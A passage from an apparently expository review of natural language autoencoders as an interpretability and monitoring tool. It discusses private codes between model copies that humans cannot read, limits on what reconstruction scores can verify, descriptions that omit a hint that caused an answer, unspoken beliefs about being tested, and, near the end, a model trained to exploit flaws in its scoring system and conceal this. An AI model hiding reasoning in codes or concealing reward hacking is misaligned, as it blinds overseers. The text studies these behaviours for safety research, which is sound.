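Training removes text that carries no information. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every initial description with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. A false claim can help to tell activations apart if it varies with the text, but this sentence was the same for every activation.

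Natural language autoencoders can work on models they weren't trained for. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used them on lightly retrained versions of the original models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. Some of the retrained models had learned to conceal a secret word. When the verbalizer described the difference between a retrained model's activations and the original's, it revealed the word for most of these models. The descriptions can therefore contain a true and important fact, but a good reconstruction score doesn't show which claims are true.

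### Identifying an activation without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) argues that this weakness is built into the method. For example, a description might first report that a state responds to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", then interpret the state as a decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, which identifies the activation. If so, deleting the second part, which says what the activation does, would leave the score the same. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, likewise points out that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even though the claim is false.

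Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a verbalizer's words mean what they seem to mean. Suppose the verbalizer consistently swaps "dog" and "cat", and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the vector. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a human reader learns something false.

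In an extreme case, the two copies could develop a private code that no person could read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments without the initial training on summaries, when some runs began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. They tested the finished autoencoders for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information can't depend on exact wording or order.

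A consistent swap of meanings might still survive paraphrase, because the reconstructor could have learned to interpret descriptions of dogs as descriptions of cats. Denamganaï's test is better suited to this problem because it gave one autoencoder's descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with that autoencoder. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original at telling true statements from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in some tests, which suggests that the autoencoder's two copies of the model had developed conventions of their own.

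Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions help a reader judge specific claims. For each conversation, he collected a true summary and several false ones that differed from it in one or two details. He scored gains on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than with a description from the wrong conversation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. For Qwen, the descriptions were good enough to pick out the right conversation, with gains of 58% to 74%. But when a language model used them to tell the true summary from the false ones, the gain was only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the model was given the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%. This fits the argument that the descriptions identify activations much better than they describe them.

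He then ran a version of the hint experiment in which the models answered multiple-choice questions without a chain of thought. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. The hint probably affects only a small part of the activation, so leaving it out barely worsens the reconstruction. The probe was trained only to detect the hint's effect, so it didn't have to capture anything else. A natural language autoencoder can therefore omit what caused an answer, as a self-explanation can, and for a similar reason, since training doesn't directly reward either for mentioning it.

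The main defence of the method is that researchers can check its descriptions by intervening, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rhyme and the odd numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts these as real tests, but says the evidence came from the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score. It also says the tests leave the interpretation open. Changing "reward" to "penalty" showed that the state affected the model's choice, but not whether the state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. This objection seems less important for the rhyme, because the claim that the model planned to write "rabbit" led to a specific prediction, which the intervention tested.

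The objection is stronger for claims about whether a model believes it is being tested. The descriptions suggested this belief in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said so. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same drop. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden beliefs and deception, where people most want to use the method.

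One such check is to train a model to hide something and test whether an explanation method reveals it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model from an earlier study by Samuel Marks, one of their co-authors, and others. It had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal this. AI agents that investigated the model with a natural language autoencoder could find the underlying cause of its behavior without access to the training data. However, the autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it may have recalled the relevant facts from its own weights instead of reading them from the activation.

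*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends that developers report what identifies an activation separately from claims about what the activation does, and treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The reconstructor makes such tests fairly easy. A researcher can edit one claim and rebuild the vector. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, she can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.
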